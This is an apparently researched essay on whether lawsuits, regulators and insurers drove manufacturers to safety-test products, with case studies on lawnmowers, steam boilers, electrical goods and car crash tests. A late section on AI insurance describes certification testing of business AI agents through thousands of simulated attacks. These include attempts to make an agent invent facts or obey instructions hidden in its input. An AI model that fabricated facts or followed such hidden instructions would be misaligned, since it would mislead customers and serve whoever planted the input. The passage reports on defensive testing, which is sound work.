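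The Commission thought none of the existing controls worked well enough. Federal authority over most household products was "virtually nonexistent". States and cities had passed scattered laws after particular tragedies, on subjects as narrow as exploding golf balls. Industry groups wrote voluntary safety standards, but these needed broad agreement among manufacturers, so the least careful firms could hold the rest back. Nobody could legally enforce these standards. Manufacturers who wanted to agree on removing a hazard also worried that this would break antitrust law.

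The Commission had a higher opinion of independent testing laboratories, which it said gave consumers "substantial" protection. But the laboratories depended on manufacturers for their income. Only a few of the largest manufacturers had a coherent safety engineering program of their own.

The Commission concluded that lawsuits were getting better at compensating victims but put "no reliable restraint" on dangerous products. It had no report of a consumer persuading a court to keep a dangerous product off the market. It still wanted to make suits easier, and recommended that every state adopt strict liability, which California had applied to a home workshop tool in *Greenman v. Yuba* in 1963. It also recommended that people injured by a deliberate violation of a federal safety standard be able to sue for three times their losses, and expected this threat to make manufacturers more careful.

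### Whitford's survey of manufacturers

The Commission's best evidence about how manufacturers reacted to lawsuits probably came from *Products Liability*, a report by William Whitford, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. Whitford was already somewhat skeptical. In 1968 he had published an article on strict liability and the car industry subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing".

Whitford searched for every reported court decision between January 1965 and about September 1969 in which someone blamed a household product's design or warnings for an injury, and found only 37. Most lawsuits end without a published opinion, so the true number of suits was certainly much larger. He added some cases on similar products outside the Commission's remit and wrote to 22 of the manufacturers involved, choosing firms that had lost or that had won but might well lose the next case. He asked each whether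 the suit had changed the product's design or warnings, and why.

Seventeen manufacturers replied, but six said they could not answer the question, often because they had destroyed the records or sold the division. This left eleven usable answers.

| Product | Result of the suit | What the manufacturer said |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | Lost | Changed the design in the year the suit began, but to suit new kinds of air conditioning |
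| Baby equipment | Lost more than $100,000 | Had changed the design before any verdict, because technology had advanced |
| Furnace parts | Lost | No change, because it still thought the design was sound |
| Water heaters | Won, because the installer could have added a safety device | Had not redesigned the product "because of this or any other litigation" |
| Cosmetics | Won | No change; a new warning would need federal approval |
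| Surface coating | Won | No change, despite later complaints of similar injuries |
| Recreational equipment | Won | No change |
| Space heaters | Won | No change because of the suit, but it regularly reviewed its instructions |
| Automotive product | Won | No change |
| Household cleaner | Unknown; an appeals court ordered a jury trial | Apparently no change; it had left the case to its insurer |
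| Farm machinery | Unknown; an appeals court ordered a new trial | No change, though complaints sometimes led it to change designs |

None of the eleven firms said that a court decision had directly changed a design or a warning. But only three had a final judgment against them, and two of those had already changed the design for other reasons. The third, the maker of furnace parts, was the only firm in the table that could have responded to a defeat by redesigning its product, and it chose not to.

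The firms that lost were also much less willing to answer. Of the 13 that had lost a final judgment, three gave usable answers, two of them only after being reminded that the Commission could subpoena them. Of the other nine firms, eight gave usable answers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though Whitford thought it might be. If the two groups had been equally willing to answer, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur only about four times in a thousand.

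It is hard to say whether the firms that didn't answer had changed their products. As Whitford noted, a firm that had redesigned its product might keep quiet because the next plaintiff could use the admission in court. A firm might also keep quiet because it had changed nothing and wanted to avoid bad publicity.

The maker of baby equipment had faced a substantial number of similar claims over its old design, and it said that because of them, the potential for lawsuits was now an important factor in how it designed products. Whitford did not name the company, but it very likely made the kind of vaporizer that worried the Commission, since a vaporizer was the only baby product on his list of cases. Liability does seem to have worked in this case, but through the accumulated cost of many claims rather than any single verdict.

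### Why verdicts had so little effect

Whitford, relying partly on indirect evidence, gave delay as one reason for the replies. In almost every case at least two years passed between the injury and the final outcome, and in many cases more than five. Manufacturers often change their designs for reasons unrelated to safety, so courts were usually judging designs that were no longer made. One manufacturer lost in court long after it had dropped the design, when it was too late to test the product before sale. It had already sold so many that it called them a "time bomb".

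Several manufacturers also handed every injury claim to their insurer and made little effort to follow what happened. One did not know that an appeals court had ruled in its favor. A firm that doesn't follow its cases learns nothing about its product from a verdict, though it may still notice if its premium goes up.

Whitford also wrote to 30 lawyers who had represented injured people to find out whether other obstacles kept victims out of court, and 20 replied. Thirteen had little or no difficulty getting expert evidence, and at least 17 worked for a share of the award, so their clients paid no legal fees in advance. But about half of those who gave figures said other costs were generally over $1,000, and a client who lost usually had to pay them. The highest figure was $15,000, mostly for experts who had run extensive laboratory tests on the product.

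That last case shows that a lawsuit can lead directly to a safety test. But the plaintiff paid for the test, which was done years after the injury and covered one product.

Whitford said that many, and probably most, court decisions against manufacturers did not lead to an immediate change in the product. He did not claim that the general growth of product litigation had no effect, or that a firm would ignore a long series of defeats over the same design. He thought his method had failed to get most of the information he wanted, because there were too few cases and too many evasive replies. Among the cases he studied, the number rose from five in 1965 to 18 in 1967, so a survey a decade later might have found more.

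He also did not ask about testing. A manufacturer that responded to a suit by testing its next model, and found nothing to change, could truthfully have answered that the suit had not affected the design. One respondent came close to describing this when it said that "intensive study" and extra warning labels were going into all products because of consumer politics and recent court decisions. The survey is therefore good evidence that individual verdicts rarely changed products, but weak evidence about whether the threat of suits led firms to test them.

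### The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972

Before 1972, Congress dealt with household dangers one at a time. The Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953 followed deaths by burning. Senator Warren Magnuson recalled at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing that the victims had been young women wearing highly flammable imported sweaters. The Refrigerator Safety Act of 1956 required household refrigerators to open from the inside, because children had suffocated in them. A 1960 law required warning labels on hazardous household substances, and Congress extended it to dangerous toys in 1969. A 1970 law covered childproof packaging for poisons.

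Some of these laws led to tests. For example, checking whether a fabric meets a flammability limit requires burning a sample in a specified way. But each law covered only a few products, and manufacturers of ladders or glass doors had no federal test to pass.

The Consumer Product Safety Act of October 1972 replaced this approach with a general one. It created a permanent regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), with five members and authority over nearly everything people use at home or in recreation. The exceptions, such as cars, drugs, food, pesticides and tobacco, mostly had laws of their own. *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (1975), an article in the *Indiana Law Review*, sets out what the CPSC could do:

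- It could set a safety standard for a product that posed an unreasonable risk of injury, preferably a performance standard.
- It could ban the product if no feasible standard would protect the public.
- It could ask a court to order the seizure or recall of a product that threatened death or severe injury so soon that ordinary procedures would take too long.
- It could order a company to notify buyers of a serious defect and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price.

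The Act required testing only for products with a federal standard. The manufacturer had to certify that these products met the standard and base the certificate on a test of every unit or on a "reasonable testing program".

Congress had required government approval of drugs before sale, but the National Commission had rejected doing the same for every product as unnecessary and far too expensive. At the 1970 hearing, Senator Norris Cotton accepted that the government could not examine thousands of ordinary goods, but asked whether makers of lawnmowers and other potentially dangerous machines could submit them for approval before sale. Elkind replied that clearing even a broad range of products would cost too much. He preferred to identify a hazard and then, where it would help, make manufacturers pay an independent laboratory to certify that their products met a standard.

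The Act also supported private lawsuits. According to *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, an injured person's lawyer could use the CPSC's injury statistics and its findings about a product to prove that the product was defective. This makes it harder to separate the effect of liability after 1972 from the effect of regulation, because some of the evidence used in lawsuits came from the regulator.

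Companies also had to report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Griffin's *Swenson v. Emerson Electric Co*, an analysis of a lawsuit over a failure to report, says that this system worked poorly because many firms did not comply. The CPSC believed that much of the noncompliance came from ignorance of the rule. The duty to report gave companies another reason not to look for defects.

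### The rotary lawnmower

The rotary lawnmower is a good example because its injuries were frequent and obvious, and their cause was clear without a scientific study. Its blade spins horizontally under a metal housing, with a tip speed of about 200 miles an hour, and can cut off a finger or toe. There were also many manufacturers to sue, and several were sued.

The first safety measure was the industry's own voluntary standard, B71.1. Lawn & Landscape (2017), a trade magazine, dates the standard's first edition to 1960. That was before any of the decisions on Whitford's list, though some decisions from 1965 concerned injuries from 1960 or earlier. Lawsuits may have contributed to the standard, but so may the industry's wish to reassure customers or keep regulators away.

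Whitford reports that seven of the reported household cases between 1965 and 1969 involved rotary mowers. The plaintiff in *Swearngin v. Sears Roebuck* (1967) blamed the design of the chute that throws out cut grass, and the plaintiff in another case that year complained of a poorly guarded drive chain. Because mowers came up so often, Whitford wrote to 30 companies listed as mower makers in a trade directory. Eighteen replied, but nine of these did not make mowers for home use or had left the business, and two refused to answer.

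Of the remaining seven mower makers, five had received complaints, in some cases many, of injuries from defective design, and four of those five had offered money to settle. Two of the seven said litigation had some effect on their designs, and the other five said it had none. Only one said clearly that it kept track of suits against other mower makers. This counts against the plausible idea that manufacturers learn from their competitors' lawsuits without first being sued themselves.

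One company said that litigation had not affected its work on safer design, but that this work had intensified. It credited the National Commission's activities and the consumer movement that began with Nader's campaign against carmakers. Magnuson told the 1970 hearing that Congress's interest had led mower makers to compete over who had the safest machine.

The National Commission put mower injuries at 140,000 a year in 1970. Estimates from different years count different things, so they do not show a trend. The CPSC's figure for the year to June 1973 was 60,500, but it covered only injuries treated in emergency rooms and included those from garden tractors.

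In August 1973 the industry's trade association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt the voluntary standard as law, according to the agency's *CPSC Seeks Offerors To Develop Mandatory Power Mower Safety Standards* (1974). This would have bound competitors who ignored the standard, at little cost to those who already followed it. The agency agreed that mowers needed a mandatory standard but did not accept the industry's version. It invited outsiders to write one, and in October 1974 it chose Consumers Union from four groups that had offered, according to its *CPSC Accepts Consumers Union Offer To Develop Power Lawn Mower Safety Standard* (1974). Committees of industry and consumer representatives then worked on the draft.

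The agency had planned to write a proposal in 150 days. It issued the final rule in February 1979, five and a half years after the association's petition.

### What the mower rule tested

In the main test in the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* (2012), a tester pushes a probe shaped like a human foot under the back of the mower with up to four pounds of force. The housing is at its highest setting and the blade at its lowest, which gives the probe the best chance of reaching the blade. The mower fails if the probe enters the blade's path. The shields must also withstand a 50-pound pull for ten seconds without cracking or coming loose.

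A second requirement protects people who let go of the handle to clear grass or pick something up. The blade must stop within three seconds after the operator releases a control on the handle. Before checking this, the tester runs the mower at full speed for at least six minutes.

Manufacturers can test every mower or a sample from each production lot. If a mower fails, the manufacturer may not certify any mower in the lot until it has found the faulty ones and fixed or destroyed them. The rule meets all four parts of the definition of systematic testing because the protocol is repeatable, the manufacturer applies it before sale, it covers at least 98% of the market for walk-behind mowers, and failure has consequences.

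The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that mower blades injured 77,000 people a year and cut off about 9,900 fingers and toes. It expected its rule to prevent or reduce about 60,000 of these injuries. Its *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers* put the savings at $211 million a year, not counting pain and suffering, and the extra cost at $35 per mower. At sales of 5.4 million mowers a year, that cost totals $189 million annually.

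Dividing these totals between the two main requirements helps explain why liability had not already produced the same result.

| Requirement | Injuries avoided per year | Cost per year | Injury costs saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot probe and shields | 13,000 | $22 million | $46 million |
| Blade control and three-second stop | 46,500 | $167 million | $165 million |

A manufacturer that cared only about compensation for these injury costs would improve the shields only if victims recovered at least 48% of their losses. It would not fit the blade control even if they recovered everything, because the device cost slightly more than it saved. Real awards also include pain and suffering, which could easily have reversed this result for a lost finger. But many victims had reached under a running mower, and manufacturers could argue that the victims alone were to blame. One mower maker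 told Whitford that people claimed bad design mainly to get around that defense.

The voluntary standard had achieved more than this calculation suggests. Its 1972 edition included a test of shield strength, and the agency found that almost every manufacturer complied. Mowers that passed the voluntary standard at an independent laboratory could carry a decal from the trade association, according to LSU AgCenter's *Lawnmower Safety Standards*, a guide for mower owners. So the industry had probably come close to systematic testing of shields without a federal rule. Lawsuits may have contributed, but by 1972 manufacturers also had good reason to expect regulation.

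The voluntary system had achieved much less for blades. The agency expected that most mowers would need a new brake to stop the blade within three seconds, so the industry had not generally fitted one by 1979.

### The industry's challenge

The trade association that had asked for a federal standard then sued to overturn the resulting standard. It accepted that mowers needed rear shields but objected to many other provisions, including the requirement that the blade stop within three seconds. It argued that stopping the blade so quickly required technology that was still unsafe and unreliable.

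In June 1980 the Fifth Circuit upheld the test of shield strength but struck down the foot probe at the grass chute (*Southland Mower Company et al. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 1980). In a study of 36 foot injuries, only one occurred when the operator put a foot into the chute while holding the handle, and the court would not infer a significant risk from a single accident. The industry's voluntary standard already required a probe of the chute, but the court held that such a standard may show that a test is reasonable without proving that it is necessary.

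This ruling shows a weakness in regulation that liability does not share. A person who lost a toe in the chute could have sued over that one injury, while the regulator needed evidence that such injuries were reasonably common. For a rare danger, a court might therefore have punished a manufacturer for not running a test the government could not require.

In 1981 Congress made the agency allow cheaper mowers that stop the blade by stopping the engine, even if the operator has to restart the engine by hand. Such a mower needed either a starter near the handle or a foot shield around the whole housing. The rule kept its three-second limit and applied to rotary mowers made after June 30, 1982, about 22 years after the first voluntary standard and nearly ten years after the 1972 Act.

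### Voluntary standards and children's products after 1981

The 1981 budget law that changed the mower rule also made such rules harder to issue. It requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard, instead of writing its own, when the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to follow it. This left much of the testing of household products to trade associations, standards bodies and private laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods.

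Voluntary standards can meet the definition of systematic testing if nearly every manufacturer follows them and stores refuse to stock products that fail. Lawsuits alone might not have produced the voluntary standards that existed after 1981, because manufacturers knew that the government could still impose a mandatory standard if they did not comply with a voluntary one.

The toy recalls of 2007 showed the limits of this system. Companies recalled millions of toys, many of them made in China, because the paint contained too much lead. Mattel, one of the world's largest toy companies, recalled more than a million. Federal law had banned paint with this much lead from toys since 1978, and American courts had applied strict liability to defective products for more than 40 years. Neither the ban nor the threat of lawsuits had led companies to check every batch reliably, and no law required them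 to have an independent laboratory do it.

Lead paint is a hard case for liability because it can harm a child's brain without causing immediate symptoms, and parents would find it very difficult to show that the lead came from a particular toy. Companies therefore had much less to fear from injury suits over lead than over mower blades. But a laboratory can measure the lead in paint cheaply, before anyone gets hurt.

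Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008. It cut the permitted amount of lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and set limits for lead in the other parts of children's products. It also required manufacturers and importers of products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger to send samples to a laboratory that the CPSC had accepted. The samples must pass tests for every applicable children's safety rule before the company can certify the product and sell it. The CPSC phased in the testing requirement over several years, and in 2011 Congress gave very small manufacturers some relief.

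Even for toys, the law requires testing but not government review or approval before sale. The company keeps the test results and issues the certificate itself. Manufacturers of adult products with a federal standard, such as lawnmowers, may still run the tests in their own laboratories. Most other household products can be sold without a federally required test or anyone's permission. For example, the National Commission listed ladders as dangerous in 1970, but the CPSC has never issued a mandatory safety standard for them.

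## When have insurers brought about testing without a regulator?

Insurers have several times set up safety tests that no regulator required. The best American examples are factory boilers, electrical goods and cars. These cases show that testing need not come from government, but they are weaker evidence that lawsuits lead to testing, because the insurers were mostly paying for their own customers' losses, which they owed whether or not anybody sued.

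Property insurance pays policyholders for damage to things they own, while liability insurance pays what they legally owe to others. If only 5% of the people hurt by a product recover damages, the manufacturer's liability insurer pays nothing for the injuries of the other 95%. A fire insurer pays for every insured building that burns, up to the policy limit, so it has a much stronger reason to find out what starts fires.

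### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). Factory owners expected explosions and the loss of a worker or two. From 1857, a club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, discussed combining inspection with insurance. Owners who wanted the insurance would have a reason to let the inspector in, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect properly because it would have to pay any claims. The businessmen founded HSB in 1866.

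The English had first tried inspecting boilers without insuring them. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the American industry's fiftieth anniversary, Fitch describes an association that Manchester steam users formed in 1855 after a disastrous explosion. It inspected boilers but paid nothing if one blew up. In 1859, another English company added insurance to inspection.

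Hartford's first policies covered property. In one example Fitch gives, a plant with two boilers paid $40 a year for $750 of cover on each boiler and $2,500 on its machinery and buildings. The price could rise to $60 if the plant ran the boilers at a higher pressure. Policies covering the owner's liability for deaths and injuries came later.

The company spent about half of its premium income on inspection. By its own count, its inspectors found 1,685,920 defects between 1906 and 1915, of which 184,240, or 11%, were dangerous. Nobody knows how many of the boilers with these defects would have exploded. Inspectors mostly examined boilers rather than testing them. In one early monthly return, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, they examined 332 boilers and put only 18 under hydraulic pressure.

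The company also influenced how manufacturers built boilers. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the company's "Hartford Standards" to 1888. Although no law required it to, the boiler makers' trade association adopted them in 1889, 23 years after the company was founded.

Boilers kept exploding, though. Hartford recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts more than 2,000 explosions over the following decade and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is an average of at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers. Explosions continued partly because factories were running their boilers at much higher pressures, typically 80 pounds per square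 inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850.

Insurance also left gaps. Railroads mostly didn't insure their locomotive boilers, which had a very bad accident record. Fitch noticed fewer explosions after a federal commission took control of the boilers' design and inspection.

The worst failure involved a boiler that Hartford had insured. It exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on March 20, 1905, and 58 people died in the collapse and fire. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, says that the boiler had been under inspection since 1891 and had passed its last internal examination less than three months before the explosion. It attributes the explosion to a crack hidden where two plates overlapped. Hartford had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but state inspectors agreed at the inquest that it was, and the district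 attorney blamed whoever had devised that type of boiler.

Inspecting boilers one at a time could not fix a dangerous design. Massachusetts set up a board that issued rules for boilers in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. In 1911, ASME appointed a committee that included an insurance engineer to write a national code. Some boiler makers fought the code, and one accused ASME of trying to sabotage his business. ASME published the code in 1915, 49 years after Hartford began.

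The code had no legal force until states adopted it. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states have put at least parts of it into law. South Carolina was the last state without any boiler law. According to the National Board, the boiler inspectors' organization, owners of pressure equipment there opposed regulation, and it took 20 bills over 30 years to pass a law, in May 2005. That law relies on insurers, because it lets their inspectors check the boilers their companies insure.

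Hartford's inspections alone were not systematic testing by the definition used here, since they mostly took place after sale and missed many boilers. Insurers invented the inspections and wrote much of the later rules, which states then applied to everybody.

### What liability did for steamboats

Boilers also show what liability did without an insurer like Hartford. Much earlier, in 1838, Congress had made a steamboat explosion in itself evidence of the owner's negligence, which should have made lawsuits much easier to win. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) found in a draft economic history, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, that few people ever sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

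The 1838 law required inspections too, but set no criteria for them, and the boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit. Langlois and his coauthors found no effect on explosions. An 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure. Over the next eight years, explosions per mile traveled were 63% lower in total than the earlier trend predicted.

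The gap shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860. Steamboats had been getting safer for decades as engineers improved pumps and gauges, so the law may mostly have sped up improvements that were already coming. Still, requiring a specific test had an effect that a generous liability rule had not.

### Electrical goods

The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 lit about 160,000 electric bulbs, and fire insurers would have to pay if the new technology burned down buildings they insured. William Merrill, an electrical inspector who had worked at the fair, persuaded two regional associations of fire insurers to support a small laboratory, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The laboratory started with two employees and $350 worth of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, and ran its first test on March 24, 1894.

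According to Brady's *129 Years*, UL tested samples of a product before sale and published standards, the first in 1903. By 1914 it had moved into a new, larger plant, Merrill told a fire protection conference (address reprinted in Schulte 2012, *Fire Protection History-Part 91*). Manufacturers submitted their goods because insurers and building inspectors looked for UL's approval.

Lawsuits would have been a poor substitute. A fire often destroys the evidence of what started it, so the building's owner could rarely prove that a particular switch or cable was to blame. The fire insurer had to pay even without that proof, and it could learn from the pattern of its claims.

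Of the early cases, UL comes closest to systematic testing without a regulator. Nearly all electrical goods eventually carried its label, though no single date marks when. That coverage wasn't purely voluntary, because insurers helped write a national electrical code, first published in 1897, and many cities made it law. Certification also missed some dangers, including those of the color televisions that the National Commission on Product Safety criticized in 1970. *Governing Safety* describes how UL had defended voluntary testing at the Commission's hearings.

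### Liberty Mutual's cars and the offset crash test

Insurers tried to change cars twice, with very different results. Frank Crandell, chief engineer of the insurer Liberty Mutual, led a project from 1951 to 1961 to design a car whose occupants could survive a crash at 40 to 50 mph. The company paid for two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II, based on production cars.

The first, built with the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in 1957, was a modified Ford that didn't run. According to The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car*, its features included seat belts, head rests and a padded interior. It also had handlebars instead of a steering wheel, and five windshield wipers. *What's Good for General Motors Was…*, a 2009 magazine article in The Rumpus, says that Crandell drove one of the cars 240,000 kilometers to exhibitions around the country, and that the president of General Motors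 called such a car "completely unrealistic". Albaum reports that manufacturers ignored or mocked both prototypes, and that car insurers then gave up on vehicle design for a decade.

The second attempt began in 1995, when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, started crashing new cars at 40 mph into a barrier that crumples like another vehicle. The barrier hit only 40% of the car's front, on the driver's side, while the federal tests of the time used the full width. A partial hit is harder on the car's structure because less of the front end absorbs the energy. The Institute rated each model good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and national television carried the results.

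Many early models did badly. Manufacturers stiffened the passenger compartment and redesigned the front structure so that the footwell would not collapse on the driver's legs. Within about ten years, nearly all new cars earned the top rating. The Institute could not keep a car off the market, and it bought the cars it tested from dealers after they went on sale. But a manufacturer that wanted a good rating had to run the same test itself during development.

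Carmakers improved what the Institute measured, and sometimes little else. In 2012 it introduced a crash test that struck only a quarter of the car's front, and only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested earned a good or acceptable rating. Some manufacturers then strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side the test struck. When the Institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one performed as well on that side.

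Insurers were not the only reason the offset test succeeded. A similar test became compulsory for new models in 1998 in Europe, where many carmakers also sold cars. Federal law had required American crash tests since 1968, so by 1995 manufacturers already had the barriers, dummies and engineers. The Institute's longtime president, William Haddon, had been the first head of the federal safety agency. The offset test shows that insurers can get an industry to test more rigorously, but not that they could have started crash testing.

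### Why the same losses produced different results

| | What the insurer paid for | How it could put pressure on manufacturers or owners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford, 1866 | Wrecked boilers and buildings | Refuse or cancel a policy | Makers adopted its standards after 23 years |
| Fire insurers and UL, 1894 | Burned buildings | Charge more or refuse cover if goods lacked approval | First published standard after nine years, wide coverage over decades |
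| Liberty Mutual, 1951 | Car repairs and crash injuries | Exhibit a better car | No response from manufacturers |
| Insurance Institute, 1995 | Car repairs and crash injuries | Publish a rating for each model | Nearly all new cars earned the top rating in about ten years |

All four efforts dealt with frequent losses that an insurer could count, and in each case the insurer paid for much of the damage directly. Liberty Mutual had as much reason to want safer cars as the insurers of 1995 did, but it had no way to make a manufacturer worse off for selling a dangerous car. A rating helped buyers choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet, which a prototype at an exhibition could not do.

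Liberty Mutual was also acting alone. If its research had made every car safer, its competitors would have saved money on claims without paying for any of the work. The fire insurers and the later car insurers avoided this problem by sharing the cost. Hartford avoided it because the boilers it inspected were the ones it insured.

None of these programs depended on insuring manufacturers against product liability suits. Hartford insured the factories that used boilers, and the fire insurers covered buildings. Car insurers do pay liability claims, but their policies mainly cover crashes their customers cause rather than the carmaker's liability. Liability mattered more for boilers after 1910, when states began to make employers compensate injured workers without proof of fault. Fitch noted that these laws made large claims more likely and led owners to buy more coverage.

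Product liability insurers could in theory do what Hartford did, but the federal task force of 1977 found that their premiums rarely reflected a product's risk. The premiums therefore gave manufacturers little reason to test.

### Insurance for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, wants to repeat this history with AI. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, Underwriters Laboratories and insurers' crash tests as precedents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told the magazine that independent bodies test how cars crash and Toyota doesn't, though carmakers also run many crash tests of their own.

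The start-up's standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a business, such as answering customers' calls. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that helped develop AIUC-1, says the standard has 51 requirements. In early 2026 the company claimed to be the first to get insurance based on it. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that certification puts the system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, modeled on real incidents, including attempts to make the agent invent facts or obey instructions hidden in its input. The policy covers losses from, for example, an agent giving a customer wrong information.

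In this case, insurers did ask for tests before offering cover. FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* reports Kvist's statement that "leading insurers" now offer AI cover to companies that earn the certificate, but the announcement does not name them, and everyone quoted in it had something to sell. The case also involves only one insured company, and the tested product is a voice agent for businesses rather than a frontier model.

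The security specialist Zeltser points out weaknesses in the certification process. AIUC accredits its own auditors. The company seeking the certificate picks its auditor and also decides which of its agents to submit, because the standard doesn't define an AI agent. AIUC does carry out the technical testing itself. The insurer would lose money if a lenient test led to claims, which gives some protection, but only if it keeps enough of the risk.

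Other insurers assess an AI system before covering it. Munich Re, the German group that now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, has guaranteed the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began arranging policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did at its initial assessment.

Meanwhile, much of the industry has been making it easier for insurers to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional wording for use from January 2026 that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for some policies that protect companies and their directors. An exclusion can encourage testing if the insurer will remove it for a customer that passes, but if cover isn't available on any terms,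 the customer has nothing to gain from the insurer by testing.

One reason insurers are wary is that there have been too few serious AI losses to set a price. If a certain kind of disaster has not happened in ten years, its annual probability could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fair premium could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about a quarter of the possible loss. Insurers can use simulated attacks to measure how often a system fails in a laboratory, but not how often a failure will lead to a claim or how large the claim will be.

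Fitch says that Hartford's founders had only the limited experience of the English companies to guide them and set their first prices largely by judgment. Explosions then happened often enough for the company to correct those prices. Everyday AI errors could provide the same kind of feedback, and insurers may learn to price them fairly quickly.

The second reason is that many AI losses could occur at once. An insurer might sell 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use one model and a flaw in it affects them all at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said that insurers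 could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by a single provider's mistake.

Boiler insurers had a milder version of this problem. Thirty-six boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894, and Fitch thought predicting such catastrophes was as hopeless as predicting earthquakes. His answer was to provide the best possible inspections, which the premiums for ordinary accidents already funded.

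Hartford also limited what it would pay. Until shortly before Fitch wrote, the usual cover was about $5,000 per boiler, which was 2% of the estimated property loss at Brockton. A limit like this lets an insurer cover a risk that nobody can price, but the insurer then has no financial reason to pay for tests aimed at harm above the limit.

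## What do studies find about the effect of liability on safety?

In surveys from the 1980s, many large American companies said that liability had led them to make safer products. Studies of accident rates mostly found no improvement that they could trace to liability. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a company can add a guard to a machine without measurably changing the national injury rate, and some of the safety measures that companies reported may have done little good. Hardly any of this research counted tests, so it provides only indirect evidence about testing.

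### What companies said

George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine large manufacturers for RAND's *Designing Safer Products* (1983). According to Geistfeld, they concluded that liability significantly influenced design decisions. But they found that the threat of lawsuits gave manufacturers a reason to be careful without clear guidance on how to be careful or how careful to be. This finding supports the complaint of the General Motors lawyer Babcock, and unlike Babcock, Eads and Reuter did not work for a defendant.

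A vague threat of liability can still encourage testing. A manufacturer that doesn't know which danger the next plaintiff will sue over may have its safety staff review every new design. In 1970 the National Commission on Product Safety found a coherent safety engineering program at only a few of the largest manufacturers, so the presence of safety officials at the nine manufacturers in the RAND study may be a sign of progress. However, Congress had created a product safety regulator in the meantime, and the study covered responses to regulation as well as liability. Its interviews can't separate the effects of the two, and safety officials had a reason to say that their work mattered.

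Three larger surveys followed in 1987 and 1988, soon after the cost of liability insurance rose sharply. The Conference Board, a business research organization, published two of them. Weber surveyed risk managers, who handle a company's insurance and claims, and McGuire surveyed chief executives. The third came from Egon Zehnder International, a recruitment firm.

| Survey | Who took part | Main results | Main weakness |
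|---|---|---|---|
| Weber, 1987 | Risk managers at 232 large corporations | Little effect on the business as a whole, but safer products and clearer instructions | Low response rate |
| Egon Zehnder, 1987 | 101 senior executives at the largest public companies | More than half had added safety features; about 20% had decided against launching new products | Relies on executives' own accounts |
| McGuire, 1988 | Chief executives | Four in ten reported a major impact on their companies and 20% a minimal one; a third had canceled new products | Low response rate |

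In their reports, Weber was fairly relaxed about liability and McGuire was alarmed. The difference may arise because Weber surveyed risk managers and McGuire surveyed chief executives. Risk managers deal with claims every day, while many chief executives were then campaigning for limits on lawsuits. Executives who were angry about liability were also more likely to return the questionnaire. Geistfeld considers the Egon Zehnder survey the most reliable because its response rate was excellent.

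The survey results don't show how many of the canceled products were useful and how many were dangerous, or whether a test led to the decision to cancel them. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, presents McGuire's figures as evidence that liability stifles innovation. Some of the products may have been useful but canceled because the company's lawyers were worried about liability, while others may have been dangerous, in which case liability did what its supporters want.

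The later surveys seem to contradict Whitford, who found no redesign around 1970 that followed directly from a court decision. But Whitford asked about particular lawsuits, whereas the surveys asked about liability in general, which an executive can more easily credit with a safety improvement. Companies also had much more reason to learn from claims by the time of the surveys, because they were covering more of the losses themselves instead of leaving them to insurers. Priest, whom Geistfeld cites, estimated that this self-insurance rose from 4.9% of companies' total liability costs in 1970 to 51.7% in 1979.

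### What engineers told the National Academy

In September 1993 the National Academy of Engineering held a symposium on product liability and innovation. According to the volume the National Academy Press published the next year, the planners decided early on that the liability system's unpredictability was a major problem for companies. They invited speakers from industry to explain how they coped with it. The papers are therefore useful as descriptions of engineering work, but the speakers were not a representative sample.

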